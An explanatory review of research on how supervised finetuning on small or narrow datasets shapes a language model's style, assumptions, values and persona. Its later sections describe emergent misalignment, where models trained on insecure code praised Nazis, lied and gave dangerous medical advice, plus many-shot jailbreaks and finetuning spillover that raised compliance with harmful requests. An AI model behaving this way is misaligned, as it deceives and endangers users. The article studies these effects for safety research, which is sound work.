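# How supervised finetuning on small datasets shapes a language model's behaviour towards different users

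## Supervised finetuning and the people behind the data

Supervised finetuning (SFT) trains a language model further on example answers so that it learns to produce similar ones. Developers use it to turn a model that merely continues text into an assistant, and businesses use it to adapt an existing assistant to their own tasks. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of only ten examples and recommends starting with fifty. People write these answers with a reader in mind, but the finished model may serve users who resemble neither the writers nor their intended readers. Researchers have begun to measure how much the model reflects those writers and readers, and how this affects everyone else who uses it.

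### From continuing text to answering

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, a program picks one of the likely tokens, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Lambert calls this procedure autoregressive in *Lecture 1* of a course on training language models. Pretraining sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, by running the model over an enormous body of text and adjusting the weights so that the token that came next in the text gets a higher probability.

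A pretrained model, or base model, contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. In an example from the *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter of Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, a base model asked for the capital of France may carry on with the capitals of Germany and Italy, as if it were in the middle of a quiz. An explainer from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives "(2 points)" as another possible continuation, as on an exam paper. Both are reasonable predictions of what follows such a question on the internet.

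SFT trains the model on conversations in which an answer follows the question. Developers first format each conversation with a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark where each message starts and ends and to label it with a role. The user role holds the person's messages and the assistant role holds the model's. Some conversations open with a message in the system role, called the system prompt, which holds text that the user normally neither writes nor sees, such as today's date or an instruction to talk like a pirate. The template turns the whole conversation into a single string. To get a reply, developers end the string just after the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues it as it did in pretraining.

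### What the training measures

Let $x$ be the prompt, with its system prompt and template markers, and let $y_1, \dots, y_T$ be the tokens of the example answer. The SFT loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer given the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position $t$. Training changes the weights to lower this number. *TUDUM* (2026), which describes how to train a model to reason in Turkish, gives the same formula as a sum instead of an average, with a mask that zeroes out every prompt token's contribution. The model is therefore not trained to predict the questions, but they still affect training because every probability in the formula is conditional on the question.

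A two-token example with made-up numbers illustrates the formula. A prompt asks how often to take a tablet, and the example answer is "Twice daily". Before training, the model gives "Twice" a probability of 0.5. After "Twice", it gives "daily" only 0.2, since "a day" is more likely. The loss is (0.693 + 1.609) / 2, or 1.15. After some training, the probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.9, and the loss falls to (0.511 + 0.105) / 2, or 0.31. About nine tenths of that fall comes from learning the author's habit of writing "daily" instead of "a day", although "Twice" carries the medical content. The formula has no term that separates content from habit. In practice, the marker that ends the answer usually counts as a token too, so short examples also train the model to stop early.

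Loss measures how closely a model matches particular wording rather than how good its answers are. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, saw this difference when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. They trained the model on their example answers for sixteen passes. Its loss on held-out examples showed overfitting after the first pass, yet further passes improved people's ratings of its answers. CSET points out that matching the writers also has drawbacks: where they often make mistakes, the model learns to imitate the mistakes, and standard SFT gives a developer no way to show it an especially bad answer as something to avoid.

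Supervised finetuning (SFT) can quickly turn a base model into an assistant. An exercise in the RLHF Book trains a small base model on No Robots, roughly 10,000 examples written by people. At first the model rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred training steps it answers the same prompts concisely and stops where it should. SFT can work this quickly because it draws on abilities the model mostly acquired in pretraining.

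Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the computing resources SFT needs. It freezes the original weights and trains two much smaller matrices for each weight matrix, adding their scaled product to the original. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports experiments in which LoRA did as well as full finetuning on small and medium-sized SFT datasets.

Access to finetuning is also changing. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, on 7 May 2026 the company closed its self-serve finetuning to organisations that had never used it, and even active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models already finetuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Another route is to finetune a model whose weights anyone can download. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) describes one such model, Inkling, from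 Thinking Machines, whose main business for now is customization.

### Training on preferences

Picking the better of two answers is usually easier than writing a good one, and preference-based training builds on such choices. Ouyang and colleagues first put a model through SFT, then had it produce several answers to each prompt. Hired labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers converted each ranking into comparisons between every pair of answers. They used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, higher for answers that labelers would tend to prefer. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model so that its answers scored better.

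A reward model is accurate only for answers somewhat like those it was trained on, so optimising a model hard against it in the last step can produce answers that score well but read badly. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, a training term that lowers the model's reward as its answer probabilities move away from those of an earlier version, normally the one that came out of SFT.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed mathematically that a developer can aim at the same goal without building a separate reward model or running reinforcement learning. The method, DPO, trains the model directly on the pairs. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the earlier version of the model, and gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

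SFT adjusts the model token by token towards one particular answer. The RLHF Book explains in its introduction that preference-based training compares whole responses, so it can also push the model away from the worse ones. It seldom replaces the example answers altogether, though. Preference-based training normally starts from a model that has been through SFT and measures later changes against that model, so whatever the writers of the examples put into the model is still there when the comparisons begin.

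### Demonstrator, addressee and audience

Discussions of training a model on what "the user" wants can conflate the demonstrator, the addressee and the audience. The demonstrator is the person or model that wrote the example answers. The addressee is the kind of user the demonstrator wrote them for. An audience is a group of people who use the finished model and share relevant needs, language or views. Most models have several audiences.

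InstructGPT shows how much these can differ. Its demonstrators were about 40 contractors, mostly English-speaking people in the United States or Southeast Asia, whom OpenAI hired through Upwork and Scale AI. The researchers wrote the contractors' instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, so the answers also reflect the researchers' preferences. The contractors had to infer what the writer of each prompt wanted and could not see where an answer would end up, so they partly had to imagine their reader. The audiences were OpenAI's customers and the people who used those customers' products. For most of the project, OpenAI picked the customers from a waitlist that began with its own employees. Ouyang and colleagues note that customers and their users can also want different things, since a customer may want people to spend as long as possible on a platform, which is not necessarily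 what those people want.

The InstructGPT researchers also tested whether the model pleased people other than the labelers who had trained it. New labelers preferred InstructGPT to the base model, GPT-3, about as often as the original ones did, which is some reassurance that the model hadn't just fitted the tastes of 40 individuals. But the new labelers came from the same vendors and were also paid to judge answers, so a developer can learn little from this test about how a different audience would respond. The researchers call for more work on broader groups of users.

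The demonstrator is now often another model. The *TUDUM* pipeline used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write its mathematics answers. Axios reported that Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, in the final training phase of Inkling. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers often took example answers from older versions of their own model. They also reviewed responses to questions that needed live data or missing tools, and discarded those in which the model had guessed instead of admitting what it lacked. This filtered out one inherited habit because someone thought to look for it. A model's answers make assumptions about the reader, as a person's do, but when a model writes the examples, there may be no one who chose that reader.

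The source of human-written data is often no clearer. *REALM* (2026), a proposal for accounting for annotators' expertise during finetuning, notes that SFT pipelines draw on crowdworkers of varying skill and attention, and that most discard the annotators' identities before training. A developer who later finds an odd habit in the model cannot easily trace it to the people who wrote that way.

### Small and narrow datasets

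A small dataset has tens to a few thousand examples. A narrow dataset draws all its examples from one task, one source or one kind of user. A dataset can be small without being narrow, or narrow without being small, though people often use the words interchangeably because many company datasets are both. For example, fifty answers about cooking, tax and grammar, written by fifty authors for many kinds of readers, form a small dataset that is not narrow. A million logged replies from a bank to its customers form a large, narrow dataset.

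Real datasets also tend to be broad in one respect and narrow in another. InstructGPT's demonstrations covered about 13,000 prompts, from story writing to summarization, but the data was over 96% English. Mathematics dominates the 15,991 examples in the *TUDUM* dataset, which also includes science, code and system-prompt examples to broaden what the model would learn. Both datasets are far smaller than the roughly one million prompts the RLHF Book suggests for a strong general-purpose model.

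The distinction matters because more of the same data will help if a dataset is too small, but not if it is too narrow. If a dataset consists of a million replies to bank customers, adding ten thousand more gives the model no further evidence about how to answer a schoolchild.

### An invented example: the clinic's assistant

Suppose a clinic finetunes a model on 500 answers that its pharmacists wrote for its nurses. The nurses like the result. Some months later, the clinic puts the same model on its public website, and patients and their relatives start using it too.

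The pharmacists wrote the demonstrations for nurses, but the audience now also includes patients and relatives. The dataset is small and narrow, with one task, one source and one kind of user.

A nurse might ask for the usual adult dose of paracetamol, and the example answer might read "1 g PO QDS, max 4 g/24 h". That means one gram by mouth four times a day, with no more than four grams in 24 hours. From 500 answers of this sort the model could learn correct doses, which is what the clinic wanted. It could also learn:

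- to be brief, and to stop once it has given the dose;
- to use abbreviations such as PO and QDS;
- to treat the reader as trained, and so to leave out that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol, or that some patients need a lower dose;
- to use local drug names, so that an American visitor who knows the drug as acetaminophen may not recognise it.

A missing warning would be a bigger problem for a patient's daughter than an unfamiliar abbreviation like "QDS". She can look up the abbreviation, but she has no reason to suspect that the answer left out a warning.

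The examples also don't show when the model should write like this. Every question in the dataset came from a nurse, so "answer briefly" and "answer nurses briefly" fit all 500 answers equally well, and a model that followed either rule could reach the same training loss. The two rules lead to different answers only when someone other than a nurse asks a question, and the clinic has no examples of that.

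Before leaving the assistant on its website, the clinic would want to know what the model learned from the pharmacists besides the doses. This could be a way of writing, a set of beliefs about the reader, or something closer to a whole character. The clinic would also want to know whether the model applies what it learned to nurses, to anyone who sounds like a nurse, or to everybody. Finally, it would want to know whether collecting preferences between answers would have worked better, and if so, whose preferences to collect.

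## Which changes are style and which are assumptions

The clinic's model could have learned the pharmacists' style, their assumptions, or both. Style is an answer's tone, length, format, spelling and vocabulary. An assumption is a claim about the reader or the world that an answer depends on without stating it, such as the reader's training, country or values.

A rewriting test separates style from assumptions. The rewrite can change the answer's words, order, length and layout, but it can't add, drop or alter any fact or piece of advice. Anything the rewrite changes is style, and the rest is the information the user asked for and the answer's assumptions.

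The pharmacists' "1 g PO QDS, max 4 g/24 h" could become "Take one gram by mouth four times a day, and no more than four grams in 24 hours". The advice is the same, so the abbreviations were style. Both versions leave out that many cold remedies contain paracetamol, which assumes the reader knows this. Length doesn't reliably separate style from assumptions, because a wordier answer with the same advice differs only in style, while leaving out a warning is an assumption even if the writer did it to save space.

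### Harder cases

Metric units are mostly style. A recipe that calls for 200 g of flour and an oven at 180 °C can call for 7 ounces and 356 °F instead, and the cake will come out the same. But converting the units doesn't remove the assumption that the cook owns a kitchen scale, and many American cooks measure flour by the cup.

Reading level is partly style and partly assumption. A rewriter can break up long sentences and replace "commence" with "start" without losing information. But suppose an answer explains that a ball stops rising when the derivative of its height reaches zero. Shorter words won't help a reader who doesn't know what a derivative is. The rewriter would have to add an explanation, which isn't allowed under the test, so knowledge of calculus is an assumption.

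"Ask your doctor" can be reworded as "please consult a healthcare professional" or "check with your GP", and it still assumes that the reader has a doctor, can afford a visit and isn't a doctor. The advice may also come from the writer's legal worries. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, decided that OpenAI's GPT-3 should not diagnose illness or prescribe treatment, partly because such answers might count as practising medicine without a licence. Some models may add the phrase to everything, including advice on stretching before a run. Rewording an answer can show that it contains an assumption, but not whether the model has learned a belief about readers or just a stock ending. To find out, a developer would have to vary the reader and the risk and see whether the advice changes.

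A neutral tone on abortion is even harder to classify because it can involve both style and assumptions. Calm wording is style, since a one-sided answer can also be calm. Setting out both sides and declining to choose is an assumption, because the answer would still do this if someone rewrote it in heated prose. On inequality, Solaiman and Dennison wrote that "lack of a position is still a position". Their position on politics was to stay nonpartisan except where human rights or the law were at stake, which doesn't settle the matter for abortion because both sides appeal to rights.

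Swapping "fetus" for "unborn child" also changes more than the form, because many readers will take either term as a sign of the writer's view, even when both refer to the same thing. Lambert argues in *Beyond "Just Style"* that style is intertwined with information, and the test gives no clear result for words like these. It works better on whole answers, where a reader can ask which position the answer takes. *Value Drifts* (2025) calls such a position a stance, and the disposition behind many stances a value.

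### The argument that small datasets change only style

If 500 examples could change only style, the clinic would have little to fear from putting its model on a public website. A well-known argument supports this view:

1. A language model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining.
2. A small dataset adds almost none.
3. So finetuning on a small dataset changes only the format and tone of the answers.

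The argument goes back to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*. They wrote that training after pretraining teaches a model "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". To test this, they finetuned a LLaMA model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and lightly edited 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the researchers wanted every answer to sound like the same helpful assistant. For instance, they discarded Stack Exchange answers that were written in the first person or were shorter than 1,200 characters.

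Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than those of GPT-4, then the leading model, in 43% of cases. They also tended to prefer LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 examples.

LIMA was good evidence that an assistant needs few examples, but it didn't show that those examples contained only style. Thirteen of its 1,000 training examples refused a harmful request, in part or in full, and explained why. Whether to refuse is a separate choice from how to word the refusal, so even this small dataset contained more than style. The trained model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but it is unclear how much of that came from the 13 examples without a matching model trained on only the other 987.

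### Later tests of the hypothesis

Most later work has asked whether finetuning can improve abilities or add knowledge. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) finetuned base models on datasets of 100 to several thousand examples. On mathematics and multi-step reasoning questions, 100 examples removed most of the formatting errors, but reasoning errors kept falling as the datasets grew.

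The same paper compares a Llama-3 8B model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with one trained on 1,000 maths problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the maths-trained model 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o judged pairs of their answers, it preferred the LIMA-trained model's 84.4% of the time. That weakens LIMA's own evidence, which relied on preferences of this kind.

Raghavendra and colleagues also tried to add knowledge by finetuning the model on one question about each of 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended. Its accuracy on those questions rose from 8% to 65%. Some of this gain is memorisation, since the test reused the training questions. But accuracy also rose from 12% to 37% on new questions that combined an event with another fact, such as who is the father of the singer of Spotify's most-streamed song of 2023. Finetuning on a small dataset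 can therefore teach a model some new facts if the dataset contains them.

Others have defended the hypothesis by making it more precise. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure how much information it takes to adapt a model to a task:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

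Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $\theta$ the weights of the pretrained model. $P$ is a program that can use the model, and $\mathrm{len}(P)$ is its length in bits, including any training examples or prompts it contains. The formula picks out the shortest program that reaches the target. On this reading, the hypothesis holds if a pretrained model lets short programs reach the target on many difficult tasks.

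The experiments support that version. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the Olmo3 32B model to 72.2% on grade-school maths. Without adaptation, the pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept that very high scores may take far more information, and they use this to explain the steady gains that Raghavendra and colleagues found.

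However, "superficial" doesn't always mean stylistic. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) defines superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain from changing only its final layer, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. Such a change made a base model safe and non-toxic, but didn't bring it level with the fully trained model on maths and truthfulness. Declining to help with a crime would be superficial in this sense, but it isn't a matter of style, because rewording the reply would still leave a refusal.

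### Choosing a stance the model already has

A small dataset could change a model's assumptions even if it added no knowledge. Pretraining text includes notes by nurses for nurses, letters to children, and essays by socialists and libertarians, and a pretrained model can continue any of them. Because the model can already write from many stances and for many kinds of reader, finetuning only has to make one stance and one kind of reader the default.

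Picking one of 1,000 possible readers takes only about 10 bits, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the maths program above had 4,358 bits. The fact that short programs can adapt a model is therefore not evidence that they change only its tone.

Counting the tokens that change doesn't show that finetuning affects only style, either. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites earlier findings that SFT mainly shifts the probabilities of stylistic tokens. But changing "yes" to "no" reverses an answer with one token, and a count of the tokens in a response can't include a warning that was left out.

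Solaiman and Dennison produced evidence for this objection two years before LIMA. They finetuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes on 80 question-and-answer texts that expressed chosen values. Seventy covered broad topics such as history and technology, and the other ten dealt with areas where the model had done badly. One of those ten questions was "What makes a person beautiful?", and the example answer was that beauty is subjective. They also trained a control group of models on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia.

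Human raters scored answers to 40 test questions from 1 to 5 for agreement with the chosen positions, without knowing which model had written each answer. The values-trained models scored significantly higher than the original and control models, and the largest models improved most. Only 6 of the 40 questions resembled anything in the training data. The control passages weren't in question-and-answer form, so some of the values-trained models' advantage may come from practice at answering questions. Still, the raters were scoring the position each answer took, which rewording the answer wouldn't change. Solaiman and Dennison suspected that the model was drawing on similar text from its pretraining, and added that this method could in theory elicit nearly any position.

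Solaiman and Dennison chose the values themselves. They picked eight categories, including health, politics and terrorism, and wrote a position on each based on US and international human rights law, "the lens the authors felt able to model". They hired a professional writer to write the answers, provided outlines for the ten targeted questions, and corrected the other answers where needed. The raters used a guide to the same positions, so a high score meant that the model's answers matched the researchers' positions, whether or not its users shared them.

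OpenAI's *Improving language model behavior by training on a curated dataset* (2021) also names Western social movements such as the US civil rights movement as a source and leaves open who should be consulted about such a dataset. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) urges developers who use the method to consider the values and experiences of the engineers, writers and evaluators involved.

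Newer studies also find that SFT can shift values, though not equally well for every model or value. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) reports that moving a model's politics takes two to three dozen examples. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) trained models on answers to a values survey, then tested them on personal conflicts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. On the study's measure of probability gain, the models' judgements moved towards the trained values by an average of 18.5% for Qwen3 8B but only 5.1% for Falcon3 7B. Training on conformity didn't carry over to these conflicts in any of the three models tested, so a developer can't assume that a model already has every stance they might want finetuning to select.

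### Changing the tone and keeping the content

Researchers can also apply the rewriting test to the training data itself. Marquardt and Brule (2025), in *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice*, had Google's Gemini write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles, then rephrase each answer conversationally without changing its meaning. They measured style by the Flesch reading-ease score:

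$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

An answer counted as conversational if it scored at least 60 on a scale where short sentences and short words score higher. After finetuning on 100 examples, OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini gave conversational answers 90.8% of the time, up from 29.4%. The content stayed close to that of the reference answers, with an average similarity of 0.86, compared with 0.85 before finetuning.

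So a small dataset can change style and leave the content mostly unchanged, at least when someone builds it for that purpose. However, the similarity score compares the general meaning of two answers, so it might barely change if one answer leaves out a warning. One hundred examples also weren't always enough. Depending on the training settings, the share of conversational answers from a small Llama model ranged from 23% to 95%. The study's sponsor, Restack, sells tools for deploying finetuned models.

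Results are less reassuring when the training content has a slant. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, finetuned GPT-4.1 on 200 answers about economics. One set leaned right and another left, but all the answers were factually defensible, were written in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. The finetuned models then answered questions on unrelated topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, and another model scored those answers on a political scale from 0 to 1. The right-leaning set moved the average score 0.19 to the right, and the left-leaning set moved it 0.17 to the left.

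The researchers then had the same training answers rephrased in the friendly tone of a chat assistant. Finetuning on these still shifted the model in the same directions, but by less. The economic stance remained after the rephrasing, as expected of an assumption, but the academic tone had evidently added to its effect.

Their food-safety experiment complicates the rewriting test. They wrote 100 accurate answers, then rewrote the same content in the style of a wellness magazine, with frequent references to purity and contamination. The model trained on the wellness version became more credulous about health, by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while plain scientific answers caused no such rise. It also pushed back less when users described dangerous delusions, and its score on that measure fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Some of the rise in credulity may reflect the judge's reaction to the tone, because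 scores also rose by 0.27 on control questions. Calling food "pure" is also arguably a factual claim. Even so, a difference in the training data that looked like style seems to have changed which claims the model endorsed. A developer therefore needs to apply the test to the finished model's answers as well as to the training examples.

Graham and colleagues also have evidence that finetuning selects stances the model already has. They put five of the economics examples into the original GPT-4.1's prompt, without changing its weights, and its answers on economics moved most of the way towards the finetuned model's. On other topics the prompt often shifted answers in the same direction as finetuning but had a weaker effect, so finetuning does more than make a prompt permanent. The broad shift from finetuning resembles emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data leads to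 misbehaviour on unrelated subjects.

A dataset can have this effect without a political purpose. Fifty answers on workplace matters such as hiring and performance reviews, written in the style of a human resources consultant, moved GPT-4.1 to the left by 0.15. The economics result was smaller in Google's Gemma-3 12B, with shifts of 0.04 to the right and 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal amount of generic assistant data halved the leftward shift and removed most of the rightward one.

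Finetuning on a third set of economics answers, which the researchers had designed to be balanced, moved GPT-4.1 to the right. Balanced answers can still shift a model in one direction if it started out leaning the other way.

### Finetuning on nothing in particular

Finetuning can also change a model's character when the examples have no intended slant. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) trained three models separately on each of 24 traits, from caring about animals to seeking power, using 50 example answers per trait. They then scored every finetuned model on all 24 traits. In 62 of the 72 runs, training moved the intended trait by more than the study's minimum. Other traits moved as well, which the researchers call spillover. Across all their methods of bringing out a trait, the average shift in the other traits was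 typically about a quarter of the shift in the intended one.

To find out how much of this spillover would have happened anyway, the researchers finetuned each model on three similar datasets that weren't designed to bring out any particular trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training moved traits about half as much as typical spillover did, and far less than training aimed at a trait. The gap varied between traits. Typical spillover lowered the model's score for caring about the user by 0.99 standard deviations, while neutral training lowered it by 0.34. Typical spillover raised the score for complying with harmful requests by 0.56 standard deviations, while neutral training raised it by 0.15.

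These side effects tended to move Qwen3.5-9B back towards its base model, as if further finetuning had partly undone the training that made it an assistant. Something similar may happen to values. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) found that later training for helpfulness weakened a concern for animals that earlier training had put into a model, possibly by suppressing it without destroying it. But neutral data doesn't always have much effect. In one comparison from *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025), a control dataset barely changed a Gemma model's scores on social questions, while the target dataset clearly shifted them.

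Answers written with no trait in mind can still pass on the traits of the model that wrote them. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues had three different models write such answers, and finetuned a Llama model on each set. The Llama model's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers, with a correlation of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.71 for gpt-4.1-mini. For the third model, Nemotron, the correlation was 0.38, no better than chance. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because all the study's scores come from a single judge model and the researchers ran each combination of trait, method and model only once.

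The clinic therefore can't tell what came from the pharmacists just by comparing the model before and after finetuning. It could finetune a second copy on 500 ordinary answers by other writers, give both copies the same patients' questions, and check which differences remain after rewriting.

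## How a model infers who is writing and for whom

Someone who found the pharmacists' 500 answers unlabelled could infer a lot about their source from the abbreviations, drug names and missing warnings. Some researchers think finetuning has a similar effect. On this view, the examples are evidence about a hidden author and setting, and the finetuned model answers as that author would, even on subjects the examples never mention. This requires only that training adjusts the model's weights so that it answers roughly as if it had inferred the author, not that it consciously reasons about authors.

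### Weighing the evidence for a character

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows how quickly such an inference could work. Let $A$ be the default persona, the character a model shows when no instruction asks for another, and let $H$ be some other character. After $n$ examples, each with a question $x_i$ and an answer $y_i$, the odds of $H$ against $A$ are:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{examples})}{P(A \mid \text{examples})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(A)} \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, H)}{P(y_i \mid x_i, A)}$$

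The formula multiplies the prior odds, which describe how plausible $H$ was before training, by one ratio per example. Each ratio is the probability that $H$ would give the example's answer to its question, divided by the probability that $A$ would.

Suppose the prior odds of $H$ are 1 to 10,000, and each answer is three times as likely under $H$ as under the alternative. Five independent examples multiply the odds by 243, which raises the probability of $H$ to only about 2%. Ten multiply them by 59,049, which makes the odds about 6 to 1 and the probability about 86%. In a larger dataset, much weaker clues are enough. If each of the clinic's 500 answers were only 1.05 times as likely to come from a pharmacist as from the default persona, together they would multiply the odds by about 39 billion.

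Examples are independent in this sense if, once you know the character, knowing one answer doesn't help you predict another. Ten rewordings of the same question about paracetamol wouldn't be independent, and together they would provide little more evidence than one.

An answer is evidence of its author's character only if different characters would have answered the same question differently. When a nurse asks in one line for a dose, even a warm and talkative assistant would reply in one line. A short reply is then about as likely from a warm author as from a curt one (the likelihood ratio is close to 1), so it is hardly evidence that the author is curt.

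$H$ can also include a setting, such as a pharmacist writing for nurses. If another combination of author and setting fits the clinic's answers equally well, the odds between the two stay at their prior value, which presumably depends on how common each kind of writing was in pretraining.

### Where gradient training departs from Bayes' rule

Finetuning never computes these ratios. It lowers the loss in many small steps. A model that was literally a weighted mixture of $A$ and $H$ would show the difference. Let $z$ be the natural logarithm of the odds of $H$. For every example that is three times likelier from $H$, Bayes' rule adds $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, to $z$. A plain gradient step on $z$ adds

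$$\eta\,(r - w)$$

where $w$ is the current probability of $H$, $r$ is the probability that Bayes' rule would give it after the example, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps. If $H$ starts at 1 in 10,000, $r - w$ is about 0.0002, so the step barely changes $z$. An unlikely character would gain ground very slowly at first, and much faster once it had some weight.

Rereading the same ten examples provides no new evidence, but training on them a second time changes the model's weights again. OpenAI made sixteen passes over InstructGPT's examples. Ten examples can therefore be too few or more than enough, depending on settings unrelated to their content, such as the number of passes.

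### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) base an explicit account of AI assistants on the idea of inference. They credit earlier writers with the basic idea. They published the work on the Alignment Science Blog of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

The account starts from pretraining, where a model has to represent what the people in a story or forum thread know and want in order to predict how the text continues. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, and a plausible continuation depends on both their points of view. Pretraining therefore teaches the model a distribution over personas, including guesses about whether the character labelled "Assistant" in a dialogue is helpful, rude or manipulative.

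Later training, including SFT, changes that distribution. Each question-answer pair puts more weight on the versions of the Assistant that would have given that answer and less on the others. Marks and colleagues recommend predicting an example's effect by asking what sort of character would reply that way.

After finetuning, the model still has a distribution over possible Assistant personas, which the conversation can shift further. In a many-shot jailbreak, a user fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model then complies with a request it would normally refuse. According to the persona selection model, the examples are overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

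The account also assumes that the Assistant's traits largely determine what the finished system does. Marks and colleagues support this with research on features, which are patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to particular concepts. Some features are active on pretraining text in which people flatter others or keep secrets, and when researchers strengthen them, the Assistant flatters or keeps secrets too. In another example, Claude said "our ancestors" and "our biology" when explaining why humans crave sugar, as if it were drawing on the human personas in its pretraining data.

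Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. They accept that finetuning can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for using a tool, and that a model can drop out of character or play the Assistant badly. These concessions are reasonable, but they make the account hard to refute. Marks and colleagues also don't give prior odds or likelihoods, so after a surprising result someone can usually think of a character who would behave that way. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, at least measure how similar the persona in a training context is to the default one. The most informative tests keep the answers the same and change only what they imply about the author.

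### Insecure code, with and without a reason

Emergent misalignment offers a test of this kind. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by finetuning models to answer ordinary Python requests with insecure code and no warning. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe that work and finetune newer models on its datasets.

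The datasets include two controls. One pairs the same coding requests with secure code. The other keeps the insecure answers but changes the messages so that users explicitly ask for vulnerable code and give a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a course on secure coding.

Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 seven times on each control dataset. They asked every model eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", 100 times each, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Both sets of models gave almost no misaligned answers to these questions, but the classroom models' rate rose to 7.1% when the questions had a classroom framing like the one in training.

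A hypothetical example shows how inference would explain the difference between the original and classroom datasets. Suppose a conscientious assistant leaves a security hole in one out of 100 programs, and a malicious one does so in half of its programs. The malicious assistant is then 50 times as likely to answer an ordinary request with insecure code. When a teacher asks for vulnerable code, both assistants supply it nearly every time, so the ratio is about 1 and the answer barely changes the odds that the assistant is malicious.

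According to *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), models trained on the classroom version still write insecure code about as often as those trained on the original. So the stated purpose prevented most of the broader change, even though the model still learned to write insecure code.

The control still leaves some doubt about the cause. Its users both ask for insecure code and give an innocent reason for wanting it, so the control can't show which of the two matters. The explanation may also be more mechanical. Asking for vulnerable code makes a model more likely to write it even before training, which leaves less for training to change. However, the classroom models tend to write insecure code, which suggests that training changed them a good deal anyway.

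*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable emergent misalignment is. In its experiments, a small number of well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately, but the effect depended largely on a difference in answer length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could again push models through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. If a model is inferring the author's character from the examples, their length should matter only if it is a clue to who wrote them.

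### Archaic bird names

Betley and colleagues also found what they called weird generalization. In their best-known dataset, each question asks for a species of bird, and each answer is one of 208 outdated names for American birds from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts that finetuning on these answers gave GPT-4.1 a broad nineteenth-century persona. Marks and colleagues mention that such a model can say the United States has 38 states, which was true from 1876 to 1889.

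The link between the birds and the states is the likely author, since someone who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century. The model seems to have picked up the period but not the exact date, because the country had only 26 states when Audubon's book appeared.

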